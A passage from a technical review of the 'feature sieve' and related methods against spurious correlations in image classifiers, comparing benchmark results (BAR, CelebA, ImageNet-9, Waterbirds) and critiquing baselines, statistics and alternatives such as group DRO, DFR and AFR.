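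Later layers may fit the training examples of small groups too closely. This can be tested by comparing the distances between a layer's representations of images from the same group. If test images of blond men are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another, the layer represents new blond men much like those in the training set. For small groups, this was much more true of the middle layers than of the last layer, where the test images were farther from the training images.

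The finding partly supports the sieve, because it confirms that standard training leaves useful features underused. But it also means erasure can act on the layers that contain those features. The best layer for MultiCelebA with shifted data was the sixth of eight in a ResNet-18. If these layers correspond to the network's eight blocks, the sixth ends the third stage, the position selected by tuning for the auxiliary classifier on ImageNet-9. Erasure there would then change the features that a simple linear classifier could have used.

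To detect this, one can fit a linear classifier to every layer of both networks, with and without the sieve. If a middle layer of the network trained without the sieve already handles conflicting examples well, the sieve may be unnecessary. The classifier on that layer can replace everything above it, which also makes the model smaller. If the middle layers handle these examples better without the sieve than with it, the auxiliary classifier should be moved closer to the input. If a middle layer of the sieved network does better than the network's output, the later layers aren't using what the sieve preserved, and refitting a classifier on that layer may recover it.

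The best layer varied between datasets, and Uselis and Oh used shifted validation data to choose it. Choosing settings without such data is difficult here too, although comparing eight linear classifiers takes far less computation than comparing eight runs of the sieve.

### The simple feature may be the right one

Erasure can also remove the intended feature and still make the classifier worse, because the easily learned feature was the one that generalises. Reducing a network's bias towards simple solutions can similarly hurt performance, even when no single feature is responsible.

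In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the simplicity bias of CLIP, a family of image networks pretrained on captioned pictures. They made the networks' activation functions smoother, which favours simpler functions. They measured the bias by dividing a network's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. After training the networks further on CIFAR-10, they tested them on two newer sets of photographs of the same classes and on images with small pixel changes designed to cause errors (a "PGD" attack). The table gives their results for a ResNet-50, with the two newer test sets averaged.

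| Smoothness setting (lower is smoother) | Simplicity bias | Accuracy on newer photographs (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 88.1 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 88.5 | 40.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 89.5 | 28.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

Networks with a stronger simplicity bias were slightly more accurate on new photographs but much less accurate under attack. Most other attacks that use the network's gradients gave a similar result. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, a small increase in smoothness worked best on average. For the ResNet-50, however, the score rose only under familiar conditions and fell slightly under new ones.

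These experiments don't test erasure, and their definition of simplicity differs from the sieve's. A small watermark with sharp edges is easy to learn but consists largely of fine detail, so a network that relied on it might not count as simple by the measure of Chang and colleagues. Their results give reason to doubt that less simplicity bias is always better, but we can't use them to predict what the sieve would do on a particular dataset.

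Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, provide a closer parallel because their images contain a shortcut. They added a single pixel, whose position revealed the label, to handwritten digits and compared two ways of updating the network. Ordinary gradient descent tends to learn the strongest feature first. Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the size of its updates across directions, so it learns strong and weak features at about the same pace. On digits without the pixel, Muon did better if the pixel had been bright in training, while gradient descent did better if it had been faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature and the network learned it first.

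Another experiment showed a drawback of losing simplicity bias that is unrelated to shortcuts. A network had to learn the same mapping between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. When trained with gradient descent, it learned the common rule and handled the other 35 pairings correctly. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it memorised the 14 pairings separately and failed on the rest.

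The sieve method addresses this problem by choosing the settings with the lowest validation error. As noted earlier, the search should include a run without forgetting, and the validation images should resemble those the model will process in use.

Probes alone can't detect when training has erased a simple core feature instead of a spurious one. In both cases, the erased feature becomes less decodable and the harder one may become more decodable. The sign of this failure is lower accuracy on images from the intended setting than in the run without forgetting. A lower forgetting weight is then worth trying, but if accuracy keeps improving as the weight approaches zero, it is better to leave out the sieve.

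## What the feature sieve achieved on benchmarks

Tiwari and Shenoy tested the feature sieve on five datasets of real photographs. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights with five random seeds and reported the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. The table compares the sieve's accuracy (in %) with that of standard training and the most accurate rival in their tables. It leaves out an architecture-search method on NICO and the methods that use gender labels on CelebA, both of which come up later.

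| | Standard training | Best rival | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, shifted validation | 51.9 ± 5.9 | DebiAN, 69.9 ± 2.9 | 72.1 ± 0.4 |
| BAR, in-distribution validation | 35.3 ± 0.5 | ESB, 64.4 ± 0.2 | 65.8 ± 1.8 |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 ± 0.6 | CaaM, 95.7 | 97.8 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 ± 1.1 | LWBC, 36.0 ± 0.5 | 40.0 ± 0.8 |
| NICO (animals) | 75.9 | DecAug, 85.2 | 86.2 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA, unbiased accuracy | 70.3 ± 0.4 | LWBC, 88.9 ± 1.6 | 89.0 ± 0.9 |

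Unbiased accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the four combinations of hair colour and gender. DebiAN trains a second network to find the first network's biases, ESB trains many classifiers that must differ from one another, and LWBC gives more weight to images that a committee of biased classifiers misclassifies. CaaM and DecAug try to separate the object from its context, and DecAug uses context labels for this.

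The feature sieve has the highest score in every row, but some of its leads are smaller than the variation between runs, and most of the scores it is compared with come from other people's experiments.

### Which gains exceed the variation between runs

Suppose two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs. The standard error of the difference between their means is

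$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}.$$

A difference below about two standard errors could easily be chance, and with so few runs even that is a lenient standard.

On BAR with shifted validation, the sieve leads DebiAN by 2.2 points. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), which introduced DebiAN, reports averages over three seeds, so the standard error is 1.7 points and the lead is only 1.3 standard errors. The sieve's results varied far less between runs than DebiAN's, which is an advantage for anyone who can do only one run. With in-distribution validation, the sieve leads ESB by 1.4 points, or about 1.6 standard errors.

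The sieve's lead over LWBC on ImageNet-A is much clearer, at 4.0 points with a standard error of about 0.5 even if LWBC's figure comes from only three runs. Its lead over CaaM on ImageNet-9 is also large compared with the sieve's own spread, although no spread is available for CaaM. On NICO, its one-point lead over DecAug is about the size of the sieve's standard deviation, and no spread is available for DecAug either. The sieve and LWBC are level on CelebA.

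The feature sieve clearly beats the best competing method only on the two ImageNet tests. Its gains over standard training are much larger on every benchmark, but that comparison depends on whether the standard-training scores are a fair baseline.

### Relative and absolute gains

In their abstract, Tiwari and Shenoy report a relative gain of 11.4% on ImageNet-A. A relative gain divides the improvement by the rival's accuracy. From the figures in their table,

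$$\frac{39.98-35.97}{35.97} \approx 11.1\%,$$

which is 4.0 percentage points, or four more correct answers per hundred images. The ratio looks large because the rival's accuracy is low. The next table gives the same improvements over the best rival in three forms.

| | Gain in points | Relative gain in accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, shifted validation | 2.2 | 3.1% | 7% |
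| ImageNet-9 | 2.1 | 2.2% | 48% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.0 | 11.1% | 6% |
| NICO | 1.0 | 1.1% | 7% |

The feature sieve achieves its largest relative gain in accuracy on ImageNet-A, but also its smallest relative reduction in errors, because it still misclassifies 60% of the images. On ImageNet-9, the sieve roughly halves the error rate, from 4.3% to 2.2%.

Some of Tiwari and Shenoy's headline figures don't match their tables. In their conclusion, they claim relative gains of 3–11% on BAR, NICO and ImageNet-A, but the gain over DecAug on NICO is 1.1%. The 4% relative gain they report on ImageNet-9 is over LWBC, which scored 94.0%, not over CaaM, which scored higher. Elsewhere they describe the ImageNet-9 improvement as three points, but their table shows 2.1, and they once give the sieve's BAR score as 72.8% instead of 72.1%. These discrepancies don't change the ranking, but the tables are the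 safer source.

### Where the baselines come from

Most of the scores for standard training and competing methods seem to come from earlier papers. In the half of the BAR table with shifted validation, the scores for standard training and five of the competing methods are identical to those in the DebiAN experiments. In the other half, all scores except those for ESB and the sieve match the paper that introduced LWBC. The scores for standard training and all competing methods on CelebA, ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-A also match that paper.

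Tiwari and Shenoy trained networks in the standard way for their probes and heat maps, but they don't seem to have published those networks' benchmark accuracy. Without scores for a network trained with the sieve's settings but no forgetting, readers can't tell how much of a gain comes from forgetting and how much from the starting weights, the tuning or the details of training.

LfF, which trains a biased network and then concentrates on the examples that are hard for that network, scores 63.0% on BAR in one half of the table and 48.2% in the other. Tiwari and Shenoy label the halves by whether a method used shifted validation data, but not every method fits its label. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, tuned LWBC on BAR by its accuracy on conflicting validation images, yet it appears among the methods without shifted validation. Tiwari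 and Shenoy also note that methods of this kind typically move some conflicting images from the test set into the training set, until these images make up 1% of the training set. Both practices should help LWBC, so the sieve's 3.7-point lead over it may be an underestimate.

The 35.3% score for standard training, by contrast, probably makes the sieve look too good. Other researchers' scores for standard training on BAR are all much higher. *Learning from Failure* (2020), which introduced both BAR and LfF, reported the 51.9%, and its network was a pretrained ResNet-18 like the sieve's, according to *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022). *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), the source of ESB, used a small classifier on the frozen features of a ResNet-50. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) started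 from ImageNet weights and included 1% conflicting images in training.

| Source of the score | Standard training on BAR (%) |
|---|---|
| Tiwari and Shenoy's table, in-distribution validation | 35.3 |
| Niu and colleagues | 49.9 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 51.9 |
| *Evading the Simplicity Bias* | 62.0 |
| Park and colleagues | 70.6 |

These scores aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues, for example, report the best test accuracy reached during training, which inflates the score of every method they tested. But the 51.9% baseline used the network most similar to the sieve's. Against that baseline, the sieve gains about 14 points with in-distribution validation, instead of the 30 implied by the sieve paper's own table, and about 20 with shifted validation. Those gains are still large, but they could shrink further with a better-tuned baseline, since *Revisiting the Dataset Bias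 Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also reports a higher score for standard training on BAR than earlier papers had.

### A larger rival and borrowed test images

ESB comes closest to the sieve on BAR when the validation data contain no conflicting images, though Tiwari and Shenoy point out that it uses a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18. ESB trained 64 classifiers at once, and the paper's table gives both their average accuracy, 64.4%, and the accuracy of the one that scored best on the test images, 67.1%. No rule for selecting one of the 64 could do better than 67.1%, so comparing that figure with the sieve's 72.1% favors ESB.

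Standard training on the same ResNet-50 features averaged 62.0%, so ESB added only 2.4 points. The sieve's 65.8% is 3.8 points above standard training. The sieve used a smaller network, which counts in its favour, but the comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the features.

The 72.1% accuracy on BAR depends on tuning with the shifted validation set, which is a fifth of the BAR test images. Tiwari and Shenoy don't say whether they left these images out of the final test. If they kept them, and the tuning inflated accuracy on them by five points, the overall score would be one point too high.

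Even with a clean split, the validation images have the same unfamiliar backgrounds as the test images, so the 65.8% is the better guide for a user who has only the training distribution. It is less clear which validation data the competing methods used. Tiwari and Shenoy mark LfF as having used shifted validation data, but *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* lists LfF's tuning criterion as unspecified.

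### ImageNet weights on ImageNet tests

The ImageNet results are the clearest statistically but have the most serious confounder. ImageNet-9 is a subset of ImageNet, and the sieve's network starts from weights trained on ImageNet with labels. The network has therefore already learned to distinguish a thousand classes before the sieve is applied, very likely from many of the same training images.

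Several of the competing methods didn't have the advantage of starting from ImageNet weights. According to *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, ReBias, one of the earlier methods in the table, trained its ImageNet network from random weights. LWBC learned its features from ImageNet-9 alone, without labels. The score for standard training appeared alongside the ReBias results, so it probably also comes from a network without ImageNet weights.

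Pretraining is less obviously useful on ImageNet-A, because ImageNet classifiers get those photographs wrong. A network pretrained on a thousand classes might still sort them into nine broad ones better than a network trained only on ImageNet-9. Nobody has published the ImageNet-A accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-9, which would settle the question. Without that result, the 15-point gain over standard training on ImageNet-A is an upper estimate of what forgetting contributed, unless forgetting works better on networks that start from random weights. The four-point lead over LWBC could come partly or wholly from the pretrained weights.

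One reason to trust ImageNet-A more than ImageNet-9 is that Tiwari and Shenoy didn't tune on it.

Starting weights can easily shift results by this much. In an experiment on CelebA, Kim and colleagues ran LWBC on three kinds of frozen features. Unbiased accuracy was 80.0% with features from standard training on CelebA, 85.1% with ImageNet features, and 88.9% with features learned from CelebA without labels. This time the comparison favours the sieve, which reached 89.0% from ImageNet weights. (But the sieve trains the whole network, while LWBC kept its features frozen.)

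### CelebA and NICO

Tiwari and Shenoy write that the sieve outperforms many methods that use labels for the spurious feature. On CelebA, it outperforms one of three such methods. The next table gives their results (%) for methods trained with and without gender labels. EnD and CSAD use the labels to keep gender out of the network's representation.

| | Gender labels in training | Unbiased accuracy | Accuracy on conflicting images |
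|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| EnD | Yes | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| CSAD | Yes | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| LWBC | No | 88.9 | 87.2 |
| Feature sieve | No | 89.0 | 88.0 |

The sieve is slightly more accurate on conflicting images, but by less than its standard deviation of 1.3 points. EnD's higher unbiased accuracy must therefore come from the matching images. For the other methods, unbiased accuracy is the mean of accuracy on matching and on conflicting images. If the same holds for the sieve, it classified about 90% of matching images correctly, compared with 95% for EnD. Reducing the reliance on gender thus seems to have made the sieve less accurate on these easier images.

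Group DRO's accuracy looks low in this table. *SAGE* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for Group DRO on CelebA. Unbiased accuracy is an average over groups, so Group DRO's must be at least 88.9% in that comparison, which is about as high as the sieve's or higher. Network size may explain part of the difference, because the usual published results for Group DRO come from a ResNet-50.

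Results for standard training also vary. In the DebiAN experiments, which also used a ResNet-18 on CelebA, standard training averaged 79.8% over the same four groups, 9.5 points above the figure in the sieve's table. With that baseline, the sieve's gain falls from about 19 points to about 9.

Tiwari and Shenoy don't report worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and accuracy on conflicting images is a poor substitute. Conflicting images include both blond men and women who aren't blond, and the second group is much easier. In Kim and colleagues' results, standard training on self-supervised features got 66.8% on conflicting images but only 38.5% on the worst group. LWBC got 87.2% and 85.5%, which shows that a method can nearly close this gap, but it is unknown whether the sieve does.

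On NICO, NAS-OoD beat the sieve by 2.5 points, reaching 88.7% by searching for a network architecture that generalises well. Tiwari and Shenoy list it separately, arguing that a direct comparison would be unfair because it optimises the design of the network. According to *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), the network it found has about 3.1 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million for a ResNet-18, so its higher accuracy did not come from a larger network. Listing it separately is reasonable for comparing training methods on a fixed network, but someone who needs an animal classifier has no reason to ignore the smaller and more accurate network.

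Scores on NICO also depend on the version of the task. On the version used for LWBC, where some contexts are more common than others in training, standard training scored 42.6% and LWBC scored 52.8%. The sieve scored 86.2% on an easier version, where standard training scored 75.9%, so its score can't be meaningfully compared with LWBC's.

### Tests that nobody has run

The largest gap in the results is Waterbirds, the most common test in this field. Tiwari and Shenoy give no result on it, so the sieve is missing from the worst-group comparisons that most later papers use. The version of Waterbirds with no training images that conflict with the spurious correlation would suit the sieve especially well, because its forgetting step doesn't need such images. On that version, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy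 of 46.4% for standard training and 61.5% for LfF, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

There are also no results for the sieve on text or on data with several known shortcuts. Several shortcuts can defeat a method that targets the easiest one. The DebiAN experiments included digits with two background colours, where the left colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. LfF switched from the left colour to the right. It classified about 99% of images correctly when only the right colour matched, and about 5% when only the left one did. The sieve could fail in the same way, or its repeated forgetting steps could remove first one colour and then the other.

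All the scores for the feature sieve in this section come from the people who invented it, because nobody seems to have published an independent rerun on any of its benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues modified the sieve but tested their version on their own dataset. Later papers on the same benchmarks tend to leave it out. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses ReBias, LfF and LWBC as its baselines, and reports improvements over LWBC of 2.2 points on BAR and 1.3 on NICO. Park and colleagues don't include the sieve either.

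A rerun could give quite different numbers, as has happened with other methods. *SAGE* lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 89.9%, but *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a framework that runs many methods with shared code, got 66.4%. On BAR, LfF was 11 points better than standard training in its original paper, but slightly worse in Park and colleagues' comparison with 1% conflicting images (70.2% for LfF, 70.6% for standard training).

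### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The most recent BAR scores seem to be from Park and colleagues in 2024. Their method reached 75.1% accuracy when 1% of the training images were conflicting and 85.0% when 5% were. Both scores are higher than the sieve's 72.1%, but the sieve was trained without conflicting images. Adding conflicting images helped more than the method did. Raising their share from 1% to 5% increased the accuracy of standard training from 70.6% to 82.5%, a gain of about 12 points, while the method added 4.6 points at 1% and 2.5 at 5%.

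*VB-Mitigator* tests models on seven versions of the ImageNet-9 images, including some that show only the background. A network that classifies those correctly must be using the background. The sieve's 97.8% accuracy on ordinary images doesn't measure this reliance, because the background in those images usually helps identify the class.

On CelebA, *SAGE* lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% for last-layer retraining, about the same as Group DRO. JTT's accuracy falls from 81.1% to 40.6% without group labels for validation. The sieve's CelebA result also relied on validation images with gender labels, and no one has reported how far it would fall without them.

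Some researchers have also moved from training a ResNet to correcting large, frozen pretrained encoders. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests such a correction on UrbanCars, the dataset with two shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for groups that account for both shortcuts. Each result comes from a single run.

| Frozen encoder | Without correction | With correction |
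|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.7 | 83.9 |
| SigLIP | 62.9 | 87.1 |
| DINOv3 | 80.7 | 83.9 |

The correction adds 45 points to CLIP but only about three to DINOv3, whose features were already good, so the choice of encoder matters as much here as the choice of correction. The sieve, which needs to change a network's early layers, has no published results on encoders of this kind.

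## Choosing between early suppression and other remedies

The corrections for frozen encoders change how a classifier uses a network's features without changing the features, so they can work only if the network already contains the core feature. The feature sieve assumes that the shortcut has kept the network from learning the core feature. The choice between remedies depends largely on which assumption fits the dataset and the starting weights. It also depends on what people know or can collect, such as labels for the shortcut or a few conflicting examples.

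### Balancing the groups

If someone has labelled the shortcut in every training image, training can simply give the small groups more influence. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. With $n_g$ images in group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

In practice each group has a weight, which rises while the group's loss is high.

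Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two simpler methods. Group reweighting draws images so that each batch contains about the same number from every group. Group subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images, so subsampling trains on 224 of the 4,795 images. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) and time per epoch. The first three methods use no group labels in training.

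| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 39 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 39 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 39 |

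Training on the 224 images gave the highest score on Waterbirds, although the difference from group DRO's score is within the variation between runs. The network started from ImageNet weights, so it didn't have to learn general image features from so few examples. Group DRO has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI.

With group reweighting, the network trains on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 62 times as often as on each image of a landbird on land, and it can memorise those 56 images. In a synthetic example with 1,200 noise features that allowed memorisation, reweighting worked only with careful early stopping, while subsampling worked without it.

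Group labels matter even more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for JTT across the four datasets.

None of these methods can balance the groups if one of them has no images. If no waterbird in the training set stands on land, group DRO has no loss to minimise for that group, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images to train on.

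### Finding the exceptions from a first model's errors

Without group labels, one can try to find the conflicting examples from a first network's mistakes, as JTT and LfF do. JTT then trains a second network on a dataset that contains $\lambda$ copies of each image the first network got wrong.

In the ideal case, the first network's errors are exactly the conflicting examples. If these make up a share $c$ of the data, repeating them raises their share to

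$$\frac{\lambda c}{\lambda c + 1 - c}.$$

Equal shares then require $\lambda = (1-c)/c$, where $c$ is the fraction of images that conflict. This gives 19 when 5% of the images conflict, 99 when 1% do and 999 when 0.1% do. In practice, the errors include many other images, and they depend heavily on how long the first network trains. If it trains too briefly, it gets nearly every image wrong, and if it trains too long, it fits the whole training set and makes no errors.

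Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that error-based methods often misclassify conflicting examples as matching ones. These methods must then heavily weight the few conflicting examples they do find, which can strengthen milder spurious correlations within that small set. Their method, SPARE, clusters the examples by the network's output in the first few epochs and samples from each cluster in inverse proportion to its size.

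They justify the early clustering with a theorem about two-layer networks. Let $v_c$ and $v_s$ be the core and spurious features, $n_c$ the number of images in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ the number of those with the spurious feature. In the first steps of training, the two features' contributions to the output grow in proportion to

$$\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

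where $c'$ is the other class. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds, of which 1,057 are on water, and 184 landbirds on water. The counts are therefore 1,113 for the bird and 873 for the water, so the water dominates early if its squared strength is more than about 1.3 times the bird's. The outputs for matching and conflicting images then move apart, and clustering can separate them.

SPARE can also run without group labels for validation. On Restricted ImageNet, which has no known shortcuts and no such labels, its accuracy on the minority groups it found was up to 23.2% higher than with other group-inference methods. It is less clear how large its advantage is elsewhere, because the largest gain in worst-group accuracy is given as 21.1% in the paper's abstract but 42.9% in its introduction.

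All these methods need conflicting examples in the training data. If the background matches the label in every image, a network that uses only the background can make every margin $m_i$ as large as it likes, and then

$$\sum_i w_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) \to 0 \quad\text{for any positive weights } w_i.$$

The weights change how quickly the network learns from each image, but the network can still fully minimise the training loss by using the shortcut. At best, reweighting can favour matching images in which the shortcut is hard to detect, such as a duck beside a narrow stream. The sieve's forgetting loss doesn't need any images in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

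### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR). It trains a network in the standard way, freezes everything below the last layer, and fits a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. Qiu and colleagues describe its results as similar to those of group DRO. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out images, and that set can be small because the new layer has few parameters.

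Qiu and colleagues' automatic version, AFR, needs no group labels for the refitting. It trains the network on 80% of the training set until it converges and refits the last layer on the other 20%, where a fully trained network still makes revealing mistakes. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of image $i$, and $\beta_y$ corrects for class sizes, the image gets the weight

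$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}.$$

With $\gamma=0$, AFR only balances the classes. With $\gamma=4.4$, an image that the network gets completely wrong counts $e^{4.4}\approx 81$ times as much as one of the same class that it gets completely right. On Waterbirds, this setting gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an even split. AFR also penalizes differences between the new last layer and the old one, which keeps the new layer from sacrificing accuracy on the large groups.

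The right $\gamma$ depends on how rare the conflicting images are, because AFR doesn't account for their number when it weights each image. Suppose the network is completely wrong on every conflicting image and completely right on all the others, and $\gamma$ gives each conflicting image 81 times the weight of any other image. Conflicting images would then carry 45% of the total weight if they were 1% of the set, but only 7.5% if they were 0.1%.

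LFR, the method in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2023), avoids this dependence by selecting equal numbers of misclassified and correctly classified held-out images in each class. It takes the misclassified images with the highest loss and the correctly classified ones with the lowest loss, then refits the last layer on them. (One passage of the paper reverses the two selections, but the abstract, figures and reasoning support this version.) On Waterbirds, selecting by loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 67.5% when images were picked at random from the correct and incorrect groups.

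LFR and AFR both use group labels for validation, because LFR chooses the number of images and AFR tunes its settings by worst-group validation accuracy.

### From 70% to 100% correlation

Ghaznavi and colleagues made six versions of Waterbirds and of CelebA that differ in how often the shortcut matches the label. They trained a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights on each version. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

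| | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 84.4 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 30.3 |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.6 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Waterbirds, LFR | 79.7 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| CelebA, standard training | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| CelebA, DFR | 74.5 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 80.6 | 74.4 |
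| CelebA, LFR | 83.9 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 82.8 |

On Waterbirds, standard training loses 54 points across the range of correlation strengths, while DFR loses 8. LFR does worse than standard training at 70% correlation. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that when the correlation is weak, many errors are unrelated to the background, so an image's loss is a poor guide to its group. AFR does better than LFR at 70%, scoring 86.7% there and 84.7% at 100%, but its best $\gamma$ was chosen separately for each version of the dataset.

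At 95%, the gain from refitting looks larger than it would against a well-tuned baseline, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with standard training.

In the last two columns, 99% and 100% of the images used to train the network match the shortcut, but only 95% of those used to refit the last layer do. Ghaznavi and colleagues used the lower rate because the held-out part would otherwise contain too few conflicting images. The 100% column therefore shows how well refitting works when the network's training data contain no conflicting images but the data used to refit the last layer contain some.

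*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* compares methods on the usual Waterbirds and on a version whose training set has no conflicting images at all. The worst-group accuracies (%) are:

| | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| LfF | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| JTT | 86.4 | 61.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| Superclass guidance | 84.4 | 79.7 |

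DFR drops from the best method to barely better than standard training, probably because its refitting data also lacked the two missing groups. In Ghaznavi and colleagues' experiment, DFR reached 83.3% with a network trained at the same correlation. The set-ups differ in other ways, but most of that 35-point difference plausibly comes from having a few conflicting images to fit the last layer on. Reweighting with JTT or LfF still gains about 15 points over standard training, though it loses much of its effect.

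The method in the last row uses the name of the broader category to which the classes belong, here "bird". The motivation is that if every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the same images and labels could equally well define a task about birds or a task about backgrounds. The data alone would not be enough to determine which task people want, so a successful method would have to get that information from somewhere else.

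Superclass guidance uses CLIP to produce a heat map for the word "bird" in each training image. The network being trained divides its internal representation into two parts, with a classifier for each. A penalty pushes the first part's heat map to match the bird map and the second part's to match the rest of the image. After training, only the first classifier makes predictions. The method needs no group labels for the training images.

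On Spawrious, a set of dog images with six arrangements of spurious backgrounds, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.9%, compared with 64.9% for standard training, 67.1% for DFR and 68.3% for group DRO. Replacing the word "dog" with "animal" lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average. The method should also work poorly when the shortcut is on the object itself, as colour is on a digit, because one heat map would cover both features.

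The feature sieve gets its extra information by assuming that the easier feature is the spurious one. This assumption is easy to state and doesn't require a second network, but it would be wrong if the task were to classify backgrounds.

A network trained and tested on images with the background removed reached 85.6% in the 95% setting and 83.0% in the 100% setting. DFR, group DRO and JTT all beat it in the 95% setting, which the paper takes as a sign that methods may have overfitted to Waterbirds. In the 100% setting, superclass guidance comes within 3.3 points of it.

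### Training classifiers that must differ

Another way to handle the ambiguity is to train several classifiers that use different features and decide later which one to keep. Teney and colleagues' ESB, which appeared in the BAR comparison, does this on top of a pretrained network by penalising similarity between the classifiers. Picking the right classifier requires shifted data or a person who can recognise it. If the pretrained features don't include the core feature, no classifier in the set can use it.

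Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trains entire networks that are required to differ from one another. He also objects to error-based reweighting, arguing that it ignores what a network could still learn from examples it classifies correctly. For example, a network that correctly classifies a photograph of a duck by relying on the lake behind it could still learn from that photograph what a duck looks like.

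His method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of components ordered by strength. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input, and Yunis takes the strongest directions to be the features that the network relies on most. He trains a network to convergence, stores the three strongest input directions of every layer, and starts again from new random weights. If the columns of $\tilde V$ are the stored directions for a layer with weights $W$, the new network's updates become

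$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I-\tilde V\tilde V^{\top}),$$

so that it can't use them. He applies the same projection to the weights. Every further round adds three directions per layer to the list.

He tested this with a small four-layer network on CIFAR-MNIST, a dataset from Shah and colleagues in which each image pairs a digit with a photograph. In the first round, swapping the digits between the classes made nearly every prediction wrong, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of images. Over the rounds, the strongest directions in the first layer changed from detecting whole digits to detecting finer and finer curves, until the network began to respond to the photograph.

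The method works only if it treats the weights as matrices. When Yunis treated each gradient as a single vector and made only that vector orthogonal to earlier ones, the networks learned little about the photographs. Networks trained with the Muon optimiser also didn't learn to use the photographs.

But blocking directions helped little on larger networks. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images, then fitted a linear classifier on each set's combined features to recognise the 100 classes of another photo collection. The classifier scored 29.8% when the networks differed only in their random starting weights and 30.4% when directions were blocked. He suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. A shortcut can stay hidden in the sieve's lower layers in a similar way.

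Penalising similarity between the networks' responses to the same images worked better, at 35.7%. But in language models, none of his variants beat networks with different random starts. These experiments measure how well features transfer to new data, not how well a network resists a particular shortcut.

### Was the core feature unlearned or only unused?

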